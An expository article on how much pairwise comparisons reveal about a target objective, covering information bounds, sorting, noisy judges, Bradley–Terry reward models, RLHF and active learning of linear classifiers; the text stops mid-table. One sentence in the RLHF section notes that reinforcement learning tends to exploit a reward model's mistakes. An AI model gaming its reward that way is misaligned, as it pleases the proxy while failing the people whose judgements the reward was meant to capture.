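# How much pairwise comparisons reveal about a target objective

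## What does one pairwise comparison tell a learner?

A pairwise comparison is a question about which of two options is better. Psychologists and market researchers use such questions to measure what people like, opticians use them to find the right lenses, and AI developers use them to train chatbots. In each case, a learner (usually an algorithm) uses the answers to learn about a target objective, a function that assigns each option a score for how good it is. The learner cannot observe this function directly. The goal may be to recover the whole function or only to find an option that scores well on it. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and most real comparisons provide less.

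### Four kinds of feedback

Comparing is only one way for a person to pass on a judgement. Take a question from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use as their running example. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggests checking a current source. A judge could respond in any of these ways:

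| Feedback | What the judge does | In the example | Possible replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Puts one answer in a class | "Jacob Zuma" is unacceptable | 2 |
| Rating | Gives one answer a number | "Jacob Zuma" gets 2 out of 10 | 10 |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers | GPT-4's answer wins | 2 |
| Demonstration | Writes a good answer | The judge's own reply, naming Ramaphosa | As many as there are texts |

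Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, formally define a rating as a map from one item to a number in a fixed set, a comparison as a map from two items to an order, and a demonstration as behaviour sampled from an expert. They count a yes-or-no label as a rating with two values and let the judge declare a tie. Much of the theory instead treats labels as separate from ratings and does not allow ties.

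*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) defines labels and comparisons in terms of the same target objective, f. A label indicates whether f(x) is at least 0, and a comparison indicates whether f(x₁) is at least f(x₂). A label is therefore a comparison against a fixed threshold. Without that threshold, when a judge picks the better of two terrible answers, the learner can't tell from the choice that neither should be used.

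Exact ratings contain more information than comparisons, because every comparison can be worked out from the ratings but the ratings can't be recovered from the comparisons. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) starts from this point. The case for comparisons is mostly convenience. Liu and colleagues note that it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, and people may also find comparing easier than giving consistent scores.

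### Choosing what to ask

A passive learner gets judgements on examples drawn at random, while an active learner picks its own questions. The active learner can need far fewer judgements, and the standard example of this uses only labels.

Suppose a pool of answers is ranked from worst to best, with one cut-off between unacceptable and acceptable answers. The learner is given the ranking but not the cut-off. Its target is to misjudge at most 1% of new answers (the error ε), with a 5% chance δ of missing that target and therefore a confidence of 1 − δ, or 95%. A passive learner can put the cut-off at the lowest-ranked answer that a judge has accepted. It then needs labels for about 300 randomly chosen answers to meet the target, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 0.05.

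An active learner draws the same 300 answers unlabelled, then asks for the labels at the two ends of the row. If they differ, it asks about the middle, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. About ten labels are enough to determine all 300. Its sample complexity, the number of random examples it draws, is still 300, but its query complexity, the number of questions it asks a judge, is about ten. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where a sample is one interaction between the system and its environment and a query is one call on a human evaluator. When human judgement is the scarce resource, query complexity usually matters more.

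### At most one bit

Suppose the learner knows that the target objective is one of N candidates. Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers. If 2ᵏ is smaller than N, at least two candidates produce the same sequence, and the learner cannot tell them apart. To be sure of identifying the target, it therefore needs at least log₂ N comparisons. For a million candidates, that means at least 20.

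A pairwise comparison gives the learner at most one bit of information, however cleverly the learner picks its questions. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) uses this limit to bound the number of comparisons needed to learn a ranking. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to language-model training, where one binary preference gives at most one bit about the best policy (the rule by which the system picks its responses). By the same reasoning, a binary label gives at most one bit, and a ten-point rating gives at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A written demonstration can provide far more, although many of its bits concern wording rather than quality.

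An answer earns the full bit only if the learner had no idea which way it would go. If the learner gives probability q to one of the two answers before asking, the information it can expect is the binary entropy

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This equals 1 bit at q = 0.5, 0.47 bits at q = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at q = 0.99. The South African example is near the low end of that range for any learner that knows who the president is and expects judges to prefer correct answers. An upset with a 1% chance would provide 6.6 bits, but the 0.08 bits is an average that already includes such upsets.

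### Sorting a hundred answers, and finding the best one

A learner wants to rank 100 answers to the same question from worst to best, using a judge who never errs. There are 100! possible orders, roughly 9 followed by 157 zeros. Each comparison has two possible results, and log₂(100!) is 524.8, so no method can guarantee the right order with fewer than 525 comparisons.

Good sorting algorithms come close to the floor. Merge sort halves the list, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items. For n items, it uses roughly 0.5n comparisons more than the floor, according to Stober and Weiß (2022) in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*; for 100 items it needs at most 573. The Ford–Johnson algorithm of 1959 needs at most 534. It compares the items in pairs, sorts the winners, and then inserts the losers by binary search, in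 an order that tends to keep the number of items searched one less than a power of two. This order helps because each comparison gives at most one bit. Seven sorted items leave eight places for a new one, and three comparisons can distinguish exactly eight possibilities. The algorithm does better on average. Stober and Weiß (2019), in *On the Average Case of MergeInsertion*, show that it then uses at most n log₂ n − 1.4005n comparisons plus smaller terms, while the floor is about n log₂ n − 1.4427n. For 100 items, the leading terms differ by about four comparisons.

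Even the best possible method cannot always reach the lower bound given by the bit count. For 16 items that bound is 45 comparisons, but Stober and Weiß proved by exhaustive computer search that the minimum is 46. A comparison provides a full bit only when it splits the remaining orders exactly in half. Often no available pair does that, and the lost fractions of a bit can add up to an extra comparison.

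All of this applies to an active learner, which chooses the pairs it compares. A learner given random pairs needs nearly all of them to recover the full order, because only a direct comparison can separate two items that are adjacent in that order. Among 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, 99 of them adjacent, and a learner that draws pairs at random without repeats needs about 4,900 draws on average to hit all 99. All 4,950 answers together still carry only 525 bits, since the order determines every one of them. Jamieson and Nowak found that random pairs remain this inefficient even when the items have a known geometric structure that lets an active learner succeed with very few comparisons.

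If the learner wants only the best of the 100 answers, it needs 99 comparisons. An answer that has never lost could still be the best, so every answer but one has to lose at least once, and each comparison produces one loser. A knock-out tournament finds the best answer in exactly 99 comparisons. The counting argument gives a lower bound of only seven, because identifying one of 100 possibilities takes 6.6 bits.

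The missing bits are about the order of the answers rather than which one is best. The learner cannot predict the result of comparing two untested answers, so it gets a full bit from the comparison. But the pair has only a 2% chance of including the best answer, so almost all of that bit concerns the order of two answers that are probably both worse than the best. The comparison carries just 0.02 bits about which answer is best, and all 50 comparisons in the first round together carry one bit about it.

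Seven questions would be enough if the learner could ask "is the best answer among these fifty?", but a judge would have to read all hundred answers to reply. Kane and colleagues note more generally that a learner with a free choice of questions could halve the candidates every time, but that human judges have limits. They cite experiments from 1992 in which too rich a set of questions worked badly. The bit count is therefore a minimum, and the number of questions needed can be just above it or fourteen times higher, depending on what the learner wants to know and what it may ask.

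### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Real judges sometimes answer incorrectly. The two simplest models, both in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026), are exact comparisons and bounded-error comparisons, in which each answer is correct with some fixed probability. If each answer is wrong independently with probability p, it can carry at most 1 − h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, identify this limit with the capacity of a binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit with probability p.

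| Judge is right | Most bits per answer | Answers needed per bit, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of the time | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The information in each answer falls steeply as the judge's accuracy falls toward 50%. A judge who is right 75% of the time supplies less than a fifth of the information a perfect judge does, and one who is right 60% of the time supplies about a thirty-fourth. A judge who is always wrong supplies a full bit if the learner knows it, because the learner can reverse every answer. If errors are independent, asking the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer gives a nearly exact result, but the number of comparisons needed again exceeds the bit count. With 10% errors, sorting takes about 2.28 n log₂ n comparisons by Gu and Xu's formula, while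 the capacity alone would suggest 1.88 n log₂ n.

A comparison that is right only 50% of the time carries no information, but a system trained on such feedback can still improve. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a training reward set by coin toss carries no information about whether an answer was correct. They then trained language models on such rewards. One saved version of the OLMo-2 model, which started at 13.5% on arithmetic problems, gained 26.8 percentage points on average, with four of its eight runs ending between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve saved versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Better scores after training are therefore poor evidence that the feedback contained much information, since some of the ability was already in the model.

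### From comparisons to a reward

A flat error rate is a crude picture of a human judge. People rarely confuse a good answer with an awful one, and they often split over two decent ones. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, builds this in. Each answer y has a reward r(y), and

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1.1 gives the higher-reward answer a 75% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%; beyond that the curve flattens. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so the data can determine only the differences between rewards. To estimate r, developers choose the reward function that makes the observed answers most likely. If r is a weighted sum of features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences. The model is an assumption, and *What Does Preference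 Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition for it: the odds on every pair must equal a ratio of two positive numbers, one belonging to each answer. For example, if judges favour A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, the model requires them to favour A over C by 9 to 1, which real judges may not do.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations. Judges then compare several of its answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to the verdicts, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned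 model to score well on the reward model. It includes a penalty for changing the model too much, because otherwise the training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Production teams repeat this process many times, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The numerical ratings used in the last stage are inferred from one-bit answers, not given by people, and the same work notes that a comparison may not show how strong a preference was.

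A comparison from a perfect judge shows which answer is better but not by how much. If the objective f scores A above B, then so does e^f, f³, or any other strictly increasing transformation of f. Three answers worth 1, 2 and 3 produce the same comparisons as three answers worth 1, 2 and 300, and asking again produces the same replies. The sizes of the gaps don't matter for choosing the best answer on a list, but they do matter when an action has uncertain results. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives either a prize or −10, with equal chances. Any positive prize leads to the same ranking of outcomes (prize, then safe, then loss), but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes therefore cannot determine which action is better.

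A judge's errors can help a learner measure how much better one option is than another. Under Bradley–Terry noise, a judge who picks A 75% of the time reveals a smaller reward gap than one who picks A 90% of the time, so repeating the question gradually reveals the size of the gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with unlimited data, these noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones do. A single noisy answer still carries fewer bits than a noiseless one; the gain comes from repeating the question, which adds nothing when the judge is perfect. The gain also depends on knowing the exact function that links reward gaps to choice probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that if the learner does not know this function, the best policy can stay undetermined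 even when only two such functions are possible.

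## How can comparisons replace a large number of labels?

To separate acceptable items from unacceptable ones, a learner needs to know only whether the target objective f is above or below zero at each item, not the sizes of the gaps between items. With labels alone, this can require labeling all n items. In some problems, combining labels with comparisons reduces the number of questions to one that grows only as log n, because the comparisons give the learner an order to search in.

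If the items lie on a line, their order is known from the start, so binary search needs no comparisons and at most log₂ n + 2 labels, or 22 for a million items.

### Labels alone fail with two features

Most items do not come in a known order. Kane and colleagues suggest thinking of films. Suppose that each film has two numbers attached, for how funny and how violent it is, and that a viewer who never gives a wrong answer judges films by a weighted sum of the two:

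f = w₁ × funniness + w₂ × violence + b.

The viewer likes a film if f is at least 0. On a chart of the two features, a straight line separates the liked films from the disliked ones, so the learner has to find a half-plane. The learner has each film's position but not the weights. Without them, it can't determine which direction on the chart leads to better films, so it can't order the films for a binary search.

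Each label can then give the learner almost no information. Dasgupta showed this in 2004 with points on a circle, and *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument. For every film on the circle, some straight line separates that film from all the others. So if the viewer has disliked every film the learner has asked about, any remaining film could still be the only one the viewer likes. The learner may therefore need a label for every film, even if there are a million.

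Black and colleagues also calculate that a learner needs on the order of D + log n labels if it knows only that films get better in one of D given directions. The log n term comes from a binary search, and the D term comes from not knowing which direction to search in. On the circle, each film can be the only liked one under a different direction, so D is as large as n.

Comparisons can supply the direction. Because f is linear, it has a single peak and a single trough around the circle. The learner can halve the stretch that contains the peak with two comparisons, one between neighbouring films to see whether f is rising there, and one with an earlier film. Finding the viewer's favourite among a million films therefore takes about 40 comparisons. If the viewer dislikes even that film, they dislike all million, and the learner has needed only one label. Otherwise the learner finds the trough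 in the same way and runs two binary searches between peak and trough to find where the labels change, for a total of about 120 questions.

### The half-plane algorithm

The circle is a special case. Kane and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any arrangement of points in the plane. It repeats these steps until every point has a label:

1. Draw 30 points at random from those that still have no label.
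2. Ask for the labels of all 30.
3. Among the positive points, use comparisons to find the one nearest the boundary, q, which is the one with the lowest score. Among the negative points, find the nearest one, v, which has the highest score.
4. Stretch an imaginary rubber band around the positive points. Two of its edges meet at q. Extend them outwards without limit, so that they enclose a cone with its tip at q. Do the same for the negative points at v.
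5. Label everything inside the cone at q positive and everything inside the cone at v negative.

Each round uses 30 labels plus the comparisons. Finding the lowest or highest of m points takes m − 1 comparisons, so the two sides together need at most 29. Each round therefore takes fewer than 60 questions in total.

The learner can label the points in the cones without asking about them because f is linear. Let p and r be the neighbours of q along the rubber band. Every point x in the cone has the form q + α(p − q) + β(r − q), where α and β are at least 0, and so

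f(x) = f(q) + α(f(p) − f(q)) + β(f(r) − f(q)).

Both brackets are at least 0, since q has the lowest score of the three. Hence f(x) is at least f(q), which is at least 0, so x must be positive. The labels of p, q and r alone would determine the labels only of points in the triangle between them. Comparisons also show that q is nearest the boundary, which extends the region of known labels from the triangle to an infinite cone.

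### A million points

The cones are useful only if they cover a good share of the pool. Kane and colleagues show that they do, using the fact that at most six points determine both cones (q, v and the two neighbours of each).

Suppose we draw 31 points instead of 30 and then set one aside at random. If it isn't one of the six that determine the cones for the whole set, removing it doesn't change the cones, and it lies inside one of them. So the probability that it falls outside the cones is at most 6/31, or about 19%. Since the point set aside is equivalent to a random unlabelled point, a round leaves at most that share of the pool unlabelled on average.

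Starting from a million points, an average of at most ten remain unlabeled after seven rounds, and the learner can ask for those labels directly. This takes about 430 questions in total, and a pool ten times as large needs about 84 more. Kane and colleagues give a looser bound. They use the fact that a round labels at least half of the remaining points with probability at least one half, so the 20 halvings needed for a million points take at most 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 questions. Either way, the number of rounds for n points is O(log n), meaning it grows no faster than a constant times log n.

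A straight line can split n points in up to n² − n + 2 ways, which is about a trillion for a million points. Each answer gives at most one bit, so any method needs at least 40 questions in the worst case. The cones come within a factor of eleven of this minimum, while labels alone can need 25,000 times as many questions as the minimum.

### Inference dimension

Half-planes can be learned from so few queries because, in any large enough set of points, the labels and comparisons of some points determine the label of another. Kane and colleagues measure this property with the inference dimension, which is the smallest k such that, for any k points and any possible target, the label of at least one point follows from the labels and comparisons of the other k − 1. If no such k exists, the inference dimension is infinite.

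For a threshold on a line, k is 3, even without comparisons. If the two outer points of any three share a label, the middle one must have it too. If they differ, the middle point has the same label as one of them, and the learner can infer that outer point's label from the other two labels.

Half-planes need comparisons, since points on a circle make k infinite for labels alone. With comparisons, any seven points include one whose label follows from the rest. At least four of the seven share a label. Suppose it is positive, and let q be the one of the four with the lowest score. The other three score at least as high as q, so they lie on the same side of some line through q. Seen from q, the middle one falls in the cone between the outer two, so its label must also be positive. The exact value of k is 5, according to Kane and colleagues.

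### From a finite k to a logarithm

If k is finite, O(k log k log n) questions are enough to label n points. The proof builds a learner that sometimes abstains but never makes a mistake and then runs it repeatedly.

The learner draws 4k points, asks for their labels and sorts them with comparisons, so it has the answer to every label or comparison query about them. For each other point in the pool, it assigns a label if these answers force one and otherwise abstains.

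Drawing 4k + 1 points instead shows how often the learner abstains. By the definition of k, any k or more of these points include at least one whose label follows from the others in that group. Removing such a point and repeating until fewer than k remain takes out at least 3k + 1 points, and the label of each one follows from the other 4k points drawn. The last point drawn is equally likely to be any of the 4k + 1, so its label follows from the rest with a probability above 3/4. The learner therefore abstains on less than a quarter of the pool on average, and at least half the time it labels half the pool or more.

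The rest of the argument uses boosting, which builds a strong learner from repeated runs of a weak one. Each run starts again on the points where the learner abstained. Halving the remaining points takes at most two runs on average, so the whole process takes about 2 log₂ n runs. Each run uses 4k labels and roughly 4k log₂ 4k comparisons, and multiplying these by the number of runs gives the bound. The weak learners' predictions don't have to be reconciled, as they usually do in boosting, because every prediction they make is correct.

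The general proof covers more cases, but its constants are larger. For half-planes with k = 5 and a million points, it guarantees that about 4,200 questions are enough, ten times as many as the cones need.

Most of the questions are comparisons, and a learner short of labels can reduce the share of label questions further. Once it has sorted the 4k points by score, a binary search finds all their labels with about log₂(4k) label questions instead of 4k. Kane and colleagues aim to keep the total number of questions small. They contrast this with work by Xu and colleagues, also from 2017, which minimizes labels but may use more than 1/ε comparisons to reach an error of ε.

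### Log(1/ε) or 1/ε, and nothing in between

A passive learner needs a number of random labelled examples proportional to (V + log(1/δ))/ε, where 1 − δ is its confidence. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the possible targets can label in every combination; for half-planes it is 3. An active learner can draw a sample of the same size without labels and run the procedure above on it. If k is finite, the number of questions grows like the logarithm of the sample size, and therefore like log(1/ε).

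If k is instead infinite, then for any m there are m points and a target for which no point's label follows from the answers about the other m − 1. Each question involves at most two points, so a learner that asks fewer than m/2 questions leaves at least one point untouched, and that point could still have either label. If new examples are drawn uniformly from these m points, one wrong label gives an error of 1/m. For some arrangements of the points, the learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε questions to get its error below ε, which is about as many as the labels a passive learner needs.

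Comparisons either reduce the number of questions to the order of log(1/ε) or, in the worst case, barely reduce it. No problem of this kind falls in between and needs, say, √(1/ε) questions. For half-planes, cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% takes about 84 more questions. When k is infinite, it can take ten times as many questions as before.

The result assumes the worst-case placement of the points, and k is infinite with three or more features. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) restores the saving for well-behaved distributions. The original result also assumes a judge who never errs. In *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) note that the original learner is sensitive to wrong answers of either kind, and they adapt it to tolerate some noise.

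### More than two features

Kane and colleagues find that k stays finite for any number of features, d, if either the points have short descriptions or none of them lies too close to the boundary.

In the first case, points have short descriptions. If each of a point's d features is a whole number from 0 to M, the point takes about B = d log₂ M bits to write down. The inference dimension is then at most 16d log(4Md), and the learner needs about B log n questions, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

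The proof is a counting argument. Put m positive points in order of score, from x₁ up to x_m, and let g₁ be the step from x₁ to x₂, g₂ the step from x₂ to x₃, and so on. None of these steps lowers the score. There are 2^(m−1) ways to choose some of the steps and add them up. But the features are whole numbers of limited size, so the sums can take at most (2mM + 1)^d values. Every extra point doubles the number of choices, while the number of possible sums grows much more slowly. Before long, two different choices must have the same sum. Say that g₁ + g₄ = g₂ + g₃. Then

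x₅ = x₁ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ = x₁ + 2g₂ + 2g₃.

Neither g₂ nor g₃ lowers the score, so x₅ scores at least as high as x₁ and must be positive. The learner can infer this from the answers about x₁ to x₄, without asking about x₅.

The other condition is a margin. If γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point and ρ is the distance from the origin to the farthest one, the learner needs about d log(ρ/γ) log n questions, again up to smaller factors. The proof resembles the one for whole numbers but uses volumes instead of counting. The sums no longer have to match exactly. If the learner can show that a point's score is at worst very slightly below zero, the score must be positive, because no point lies that close to the boundary. The margin can be tiny, since shrinking γ/ρ from a thousandth to a millionth only doubles the bound. The factor d can't be removed, because with enough features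 even a wide margin doesn't help.

Suppose a judge uses a checklist of N yes-or-no features, such as whether a chatbot's answer cites a source, and accepts an answer if a weighted sum of its features is high enough. There are 2ᴺ possible combinations of features. With labels alone, the learner may have to ask about every combination because, as on the circle, any one of them could be the only one the judge accepts. With comparisons, O(N² log² N) questions are enough. No set of yes-or-no questions could do much better, since weighted sums can divide the combinations into accepted and rejected in 2^Θ(N²) different ways.

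N² describes the growth rate, and the actual guarantee is a good deal weaker. Working the constants of the 2017 proof through gives these figures:

| Features (N) | Labels alone, at worst (2ᴺ) | N² | Guaranteed average with comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 400 | 620,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 900 | 1.6 million |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 1,600 | 3.1 million |

With 20 features, the guaranteed reduction in the number of questions is less than half. With 40, it is a factor of about 350,000. The learner may do much better in practice than its guarantee, as the cones do for half-planes.

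### Few questions, long computations

All these bounds count only questions to the judge, not the learner's own computation. In every round, the learner checks whether each unlabelled point's label follows from the answers so far. Each check requires solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers handle well. This is manageable for a list of a million points, but the checklist of 40 features would require about a trillion linear programs in the first round alone. Kane and colleagues left open whether a better method could find all the labels in a time that grows like a power of N.

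A few comparisons can contain enough information to solve a problem even when no known algorithm solves it efficiently. The subset-sum problem, for example, is to decide whether some of N given numbers add up to exactly zero. *Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2017) treats the numbers as the unknown weights and the subsets as the corners of the hypercube. It shows that O(N² log N) questions are enough, where each question is whether one subset has a larger sum than another, or whether a subset's sum is at least zero. Yet subset-sum is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The difficulty lies in choosing the right questions and drawing conclusions from the answers.

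Their result for 3-SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n numbers add up to zero, is similar. O(n log² n) questions are enough, whereas the simple algorithm takes time that grows like n². They leave open how much computing time the small number of questions can save.

Using more computation to reduce the number of human judgments may be worthwhile for a developer who pays people to judge answers, since computing often costs less. It is no longer worthwhile when the computation grows exponentially.

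### Later improvements

The same paper by Kane, Lovett and Moran also lowers the general bound from O(k log k log n) to O((k + d log k) log n). The improvement comes from the sorting step. Sorting m items normally takes about m log₂ m comparisons because any order is possible, but a linear function of d features can put m points in at most about m^(2d) orders. A method that Fredman published in 1976 uses this limit to sort with about 2m comparisons when m is much larger than d. For the checklist, this removes one of the two logarithmic factors and leaves O(N² log N). The paper also eliminates the random draws while adding almost no questions. Kane, Lovett and Moran conjecture that the last logarithmic factor can also be removed, which would match the minimum up to a constant.

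Other work reduces what the learner has to remember. On a line, a learner that sees points one at a time needs to store only the two on either side of the change in label. Kane and colleagues say that ten points are enough for half-planes, and they asked whether a finite k always makes such a small memory possible. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) partly answers this question by showing that a small memory is possible under a stronger condition, in which a small stored subset preserves everything the learner could infer from the full sample.

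Inference dimension is also useful when the learner asks for no comparisons. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) study a stream of T examples, most of them random, into which an adversary inserts others with correct labels. The learner predicts each label or abstains, and then sees the true one. Errors are wrong predictions on any example and abstentions on random ones. If the inference dimension k is finite, the expected number of errors grows no faster than about T^(1−1/k), which is T^(4/5) for half-planes. A looser version of inference dimension lowers the half-plane bound to T^(2/3). For a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are roughly 63,000 and 10,000 errors.

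A learner can also get more information from a judge by asking other kinds of questions. *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) proves that O(d log² d log(n/δ)) labels are enough for any n points if the learner may ask for labels of points it has made up. That is close to the minimum of about d log n. But an invented point may mean nothing to a person. Comparisons avoid this problem. Apart from the constant b, asking which of two films is better is the same as asking for the label of their difference. The difference is not a real film, but the viewer can still answer because both of the films being compared are real.

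Kane, Lovett and Moran (2018), in *Generalized comparison trees for point-location problems*, let the learner weight the two sides, for example by asking whether one film's score is more than three times another's. O(d⁴ log d log n) such questions are enough for any points and any number of features, so the bad cases in three dimensions disappear. But the weights can be any numbers, and a viewer who can easily pick the better of two films may not know whether it is 3.1 or 3.2 times as good. Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions*, regard this need for infinite precision as a serious limitation in both practice and theory.

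Ben-Eliezer and colleagues instead ask about the direction of change, as in "is this patient recovering or getting sicker?" This works when f is a polynomial of degree d in one variable. Labels alone already fail at degree two, but O(d³ log n) questions about the signs of f and its derivatives are enough. If any one of the relevant derivatives is unavailable, the learner again needs about n questions. They listed finding a simple set of questions for half-spaces with three features as an open problem.

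## When do comparisons save little or nothing?

The half-plane algorithm works because answers about a few films determine the labels of many others. Kane and colleagues also constructed sets of items where this never happens. For these sets, a learner needs about as many questions as there are items, even if it can compare any two of them.

### A bad case with three features

Number the items from 1 to n, and give item j the three features 10ʲ, j × 10ʲ and j² × 10ʲ. The learner faces one of n + 1 possible judges. Judge 0 rejects every item, and each of the others accepts only the item that shares their number. Judge i gives item j the score

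f = 10ʲ × (1 − 2(j − i)²).

Multiplying out the brackets turns this into a weighted sum of the three features, so every judge has a linear objective. With four items, the scores are:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 0 | −10 | −700 | −17,000 | −310,000 |
| Judge 1 | 10 | −100 | −7,000 | −170,000 |
| Judge 2 | −10 | 100 | −1,000 | −70,000 |
| Judge 3 | −70 | −100 | 1,000 | −10,000 |
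| Judge 4 | −170 | −700 | −1,000 | 10,000 |

The numbers in every row grow from left to right if you ignore the minus signs. All five judges therefore put the items in the same order by distance from the boundary, so asking which of two items is closer to it doesn't help tell the judges apart.

Asking which item is better helps very little. Judge 0 always prefers the lower-numbered item, and so does every other judge unless the higher-numbered item is the one that judge accepts. If the learner asks about items 2 and 4 and the answer is item 2, it rules out only judge 4. A "reject" label also rules out one judge. The learner must rule out n judges to be sure it is facing judge 0, so it needs n questions, as many as with labels alone.

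A comparison can carry up to one bit, but here the learner can nearly always predict the answer. With a million equally likely judges, a comparison has about a one-in-a-million chance of a surprising result, so it carries about 0.00002 bits. On the circle of films, scores rose steadily towards the viewer's favourite, so the learner could use comparisons to tell which way to search. Here the features differ so much in size that comparisons don't reveal any such slope.

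Those differences also make the example unrealistic. If the features must be 64-bit integers, the construction works for at most 16 items. A cleverer arrangement might include more, but Kane and colleagues' bound for items with short descriptions rules out any such set of more than about 3,200 items with three 64-bit features. Such a set of a million items would need features with over 6,000 digits.

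### A wide margin with many features

With enough features, comparisons can fail even when the numbers are small and every item is far from the boundary. Kane and colleagues' second construction has n items and n + 1 features, with one feature unique to each item and one shared by all.

Suppose every recipe in a cookbook contains cream and one ingredient found in no other recipe. A diner who dislikes cream either rejects every recipe or likes exactly one because of its special ingredient. Tiny differences in the weights fix the order of the rejected recipes, which is the same for every possible diner. As before, each answer rules out at most one diner, so the learner needs n questions.

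If every recipe is a vector of length 1, each is at least 1/8 away from the boundary. This wide margin doesn't help, because a diner's opinion of saffron has no bearing on their opinion of anchovies. The bound for wide margins grows with the number of features, and here there are more features than recipes.

### Comparisons and choice are weak alone

Both examples depend on a very particular placement of the items. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett) studies less contrived data, with points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball and a linear boundary somewhere in it. It analyzes separately what a learner gains from comparisons and from choosing its own questions. In the table, learners with comparisons can also get labels. The last column shows how much each bound grows when d is 10 and the permitted error ε falls from 1% to 0.001%.

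| Feedback | Bound | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels | d/ε | 1,000 times |
| Chosen labels | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) | 285 times |
| Random comparisons | at least 1/ε | 1,000 times |
| Chosen comparisons | d log(1/ε) | 2.5 times |

The formulas leave out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, and the one for chosen labels also leaves out a factor that depends on d. The two rows for random feedback give the number of points a judge assesses, and the other two give the number of questions.

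Chosen labels do so badly because a high-dimensional ball has room for many separate thin caps, each with 2ε of its volume. A judge might reject one cap and accept everything else. A label inside one cap gives no information about the others, so the learner has to check a large share of them. A flat disc has little room for separate caps. Nine labels evenly spaced around its rim are enough to detect any rejected cap larger than 1% of its area, and 87 are enough for 0.001%. A ball in ten dimensions has room for far more caps. As the dimension d grows, the exponent in the table approaches 1 and the benefit of choosing labels nearly disappears.

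Random comparisons fail for a different reason. If one judge accepts the whole ball, another rejects only a cap with 2% of the volume, and their boundaries are parallel, both judges rank all the points in the same order. Only the label of a point in the cap can then distinguish them. A learner that draws 12 random points and gets all 12 labels and all 66 comparisons still has a 78% chance of having drawn no point from the cap.

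Chosen comparisons succeed because the learner can find the direction in which scores rise separately from the cut-off. To find the direction, it treats each comparison as a label for the difference between two points and applies a method that Balcan and Long published in 2013 for boundaries through the origin. It then orders a fresh sample of points along that direction and uses labels to find the cut-off by binary search.

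The whole procedure takes about d log(1/ε) questions, and no other set of yes-or-no questions could do much better. It works for every log-concave distribution, including normal distributions and uniform distributions over any convex shape. However, the learner has to know the distribution exactly, unless the points are already centred on zero with the same spread in every direction.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

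The logarithmic bound relies on a weak learner that sometimes abstains but never makes a mistake. Rivest and Sloan proposed this standard in the late 1980s under the name "reliable and probably useful" learning. The error ε here is the share of points on which the learner abstains. The standard would suit a system that must not give wrong answers but can pass hard cases to a person.

Labels alone are a very poor way to reach such certainty. Suppose the judge has accepted every labelled point. The learner can safely accept any point inside the smallest convex shape that contains them, but a boundary could still separate a point outside that shape from the accepted points. In ten dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, and the inner ball with half the radius holds less than 0.1% of it. The learner therefore needs labelled points all over the surface.

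For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bounds come to:

| Feedback | Bound for a learner that never errs | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
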